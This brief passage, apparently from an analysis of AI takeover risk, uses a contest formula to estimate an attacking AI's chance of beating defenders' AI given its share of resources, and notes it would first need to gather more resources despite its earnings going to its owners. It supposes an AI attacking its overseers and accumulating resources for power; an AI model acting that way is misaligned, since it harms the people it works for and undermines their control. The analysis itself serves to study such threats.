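If the defenders' AI is reliable and as capable as the attacker's, the two sides have equal skill in the contest formula and only their resources differ. An attacking AI with 1% of the resources would then have a 1% chance of winning at $r=1$ and almost none at $r=20$. To improve its chances, it would first have to gain more resources, which could be slow, since the income from its work would normally go to its owners.
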